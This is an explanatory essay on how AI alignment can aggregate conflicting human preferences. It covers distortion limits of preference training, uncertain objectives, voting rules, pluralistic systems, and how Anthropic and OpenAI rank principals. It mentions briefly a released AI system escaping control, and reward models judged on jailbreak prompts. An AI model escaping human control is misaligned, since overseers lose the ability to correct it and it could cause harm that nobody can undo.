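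Comparisons that record which answer people prefer, but not how strongly, can hurt minorities. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US government aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average utility, however many comparisons it has. They add that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

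### How far training can fall short

Their proof assumes that people always choose what they prefer. Real raters are less consistent when they like two answers almost equally, so their choices give some information about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that every answer has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. If one answer's utility is higher than another's by d, the person chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what they prefer.

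Dividing the values by ten and setting β to 5 changes the result in the earlier case of 60 people with slight preferences and 40 with strong ones. The 60 now choose A only about 62% of the time, because they barely care, while the 40 choose B about 98% of the time. A wins only 38% of comparisons, so the comparisons favour B, which also has the higher average utility.

Hesitation cannot fully solve the problem, because nobody can choose an answer more than 100% of the time, however much they want it. Suppose 20% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, and the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β at 5, the 20% nearly always choose the special answer, and the 80% choose it about 38% of the time. It therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons, like every other answer, so the comparisons cannot distinguish it. But its average utility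 is 0.2, while the others average 0.08. With many possible answers, a training method will probably miss the special one and give people only 40% of the average utility they could have had.

Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves in the worst case. When each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

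(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This limit is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, achieves it. When β is large, the worst case for standard training is at least about twice as bad.

Developers also usually keep the trained model close to the one they started with, and standard training can then do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with β. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the model will hardly ever give. Training then ranks the two answers by how well each does against the third, rather than by which one people prefer, and the model ends up favoring the wrong one.

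These are worst cases, and the exponential one arises only when the compared responses differ greatly from those the model would produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Not everyone accepts this pessimistic reading. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists a reply from the same year whose title describes standard training as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

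A method that achieved the highest average could still treat some groups badly. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans choose a model for the whole country. All-white samples seemed to produce a better national average than representative samples, but left non-white people worse off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether one system can give the same guarantee to many overlapping groups without needing vastly more data.

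### Leaving the objective uncertain

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. He relied mainly on impossibility theorems from population ethics, the study of choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. Every precise rule in that field seems to have some implication that people find unacceptable.

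Suppose a million people each have a welfare of 100. A rule that maximises total welfare would rank this population below one of 200 million people whose lives, at a welfare of 1, are barely worth living. A rule that maximises average welfare avoids this, but it would rank adding a thousand people in torment, at a welfare of −100, above adding another million people with good lives, at a welfare of 50. Adding the people in torment would lower the average only to 99.8, while adding the people with good lives would lower it to 75.

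Eckersley proposed that a machine should have uncertain objectives. It could leave some pairs of options unranked, or give each possible ranking a probability. He proved that the impossibility theorems then become statements about how uncertain the machine must be. In the case of Ann, Ben and Cara, at most two of the claims "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" can be true, so the machine must give at least one of them a probability of two thirds or less.

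Siththaranjan and colleagues built something similar on a small scale. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one score, and the range is wide where raters disagree. They trained it on a mixture of ratings for helpfulness and ratings for avoiding harm, without labelling which was which. Then they tested it on "jailbreaks", requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. The best version of the new model, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

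The main difficulty with Eckersley's proposal is that disagreement differs from uncertainty. A robot that does not know whether its owner likes paperclips can learn the answer by watching. The assistant may know exactly what Ann, Ben and Cara want and still have no basis for choosing between them. It also has to respond when they ask their question. If it picks the answer with the highest expected score, it has an ordinary objective again, and someone has to choose the probabilities. Uncertainty is more useful as a reason to pause and let people decide, but they then face the same disagreement.

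### Principles that people could accept

Gabriel, who set out the six possible targets for a single user, thinks people who disagree about morality might still agree on fair principles for AI. In his 2020 paper, he considers three ways to find them.

One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. People with different religions or philosophies may support the same principle for different reasons, as many do with basic human rights. However, the PRISM answers suggest that people may agree on the wording of a principle while disagreeing about its meaning. Nearly half of the respondents asked for truthfulness, but a model that relied on expert opinion would disappoint those who wanted to hear unpopular views.

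Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing who they will be. This works well for the college chatbot. Someone who might be rich or poor would want it to mention the Pell Grant, since reading about it takes little time and missing it could keep them from getting a degree. But philosophers disagree about what people would choose in harder cases. Suppose one policy gives everyone 5, while another gives 90% of people 10 and the rest 1. Harsanyi thought people would maximise the average, which favours the unequal policy by 9.1 to 5. Rawls thought they would protect whoever ends up worst off, which favours the equal one.

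Gabriel's remaining route is to combine people's actual views, by voting or some other method from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups make decisions. This asks real people instead of imagining what they would say, but it brings back the problems of cycles, lost intensity and misreporting. LaCroix's point that people can accept a fair process and still get a bad proxy applies to all three routes.

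### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues accept these difficulties and argue that developers should deal with them openly. In their position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), they ask which people should provide input, what kind of feedback they should give, and how developers should combine and use it. If training already amounts to an election, there is a strong case for choosing its rules deliberately. A developer could decide, for example, whether to favour the majority's preference, a compromise, or the preference of whoever has most to lose.

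Alternative rules have their own drawbacks. *Maximal lotteries*, the voting rule behind Nash learning, would settle the dispute among Ann, Ben and Cara by giving each answer a one-in-three chance. That is fair, but someone who asks the same political question twice may get a balanced answer and then a refusal. Other rules prevent raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. The main example in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is "random dictatorship", which picks one person by lot and does what that person wants.

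A more serious objection is that someone must choose the voters and the options before a voting rule can be applied. Models usually supply the options. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, when models produced four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one answer leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time. Raters who wanted such an answer usually could not vote for one. When the researchers asked for four answers that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. This improvement is easy to make, but someone has to notice what the options leave out.

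### Systems with more than one answer

A system may not need to settle disagreements. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three kinds of system that could reflect several views. One lays out the range of reasonable answers, another takes on whichever perspective its user asks for, and a third varies its answers so that each view appears about as often as people in some population hold it.

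Developers can build separate models for different countries. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn survey answers into about 500,000 pairs of responses, then trained models to reflect five countries. These models came up to 27.7% closer to the countries' measured values than strong alternatives did. People in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the new answers more typical of their country. But the researchers didn't ask which answers people agreed with. A model that gives typically Indian answers could serve Indians with minority views no better than an American model does.

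Mitic and colleagues suggest offering people a choice of systems with different priorities. They calculate that two imaginary systems, one with honesty as its only priority and the other with autonomy, would suit their participants better than all 23 real models together, reducing the average shortfall by 47%. They acknowledge that this result depends on their measure of a good match, which always favours extreme systems. Few people would want an assistant that sacrificed everything else for honesty, but a wider choice could still help the 37% of participants who put autonomy or helpfulness first.

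The best objection to all these proposals is that some decisions, like the choice of a bus route, affect everyone at once. A hospital system that assigns the last intensive care bed has to choose a patient and cannot just present the range of reasonable views. Even in conversation, someone has to decide which views are reasonable. An assistant that adapts to its user also needs limits that protect other people, and people disagree about those limits too.

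### Managing conflict

In a 2025 paper that compares society to a patchwork quilt, Joel Leibo and colleagues say they think AI developers should aim to manage conflict instead of looking for values everyone will come to share. They don't believe that people would agree if they reasoned long enough. People who disagree deeply often live together peacefully because they share conventions for how to behave in particular places, such as a courtroom, a church or a pub. Leibo and colleagues want AI systems that communities can adapt, and that learn what is appropriate in each setting, keep adjusting as norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one.

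This fits how people already handle disagreement, and it is easier for a machine than finding the correct morality. But it gives up the combined objective that would have saved the mismatch definition, since a system would have many local standards to meet and no overall score. People also disagree about the rules for living together. If a community's conventions silence some of its members, a system that follows the conventions will keep the peace but disadvantage those members. If outsiders overrule the conventions, they need a standard that applies beyond the community, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Local adjustment also works poorly for mistakes that nobody can undo, such as releasing a system that then escapes control.

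### Who ranks the principals now

AI companies have not waited for a settled theory. They publish documents that say whose instructions prevail when their principals disagree.

The version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build products with Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users, but it cannot turn Claude against their basic interests. For example, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Claude should also refuse if Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, although the constitution gives a higher priority to not undermining human oversight of AI.

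OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a "chain of command" in which the company's own rules come first, then instructions from developers (its business customers), then instructions from users. Defaults come last, and developers and users can change them.

A strict ranking of this kind avoids cycles by giving up Arrow's condition that no single party should always prevail. The party at the top decides whenever it has a preference, and the others decide only what it leaves open. There are practical reasons for such a ranking, since a company is legally responsible for its product and can forbid things that a customer or user might want for harmful purposes. But the ranking settles conflicts only among the people who give the system instructions. Someone whose street fills with traffic because of a navigation app is considered only where the company has written a rule to protect outsiders.

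Company employees write these documents. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, was the main author of its constitution, and the company also took comments from outside experts and Claude models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found only one attempt to involve the public in writing such a constitution, and it included only US citizens. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that outsiders can criticise and help improve.

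In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI turned the disagreements it found into proposed changes, and its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, practical limits and changes the company had already planned. OpenAI says public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the chain of command. The company did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.
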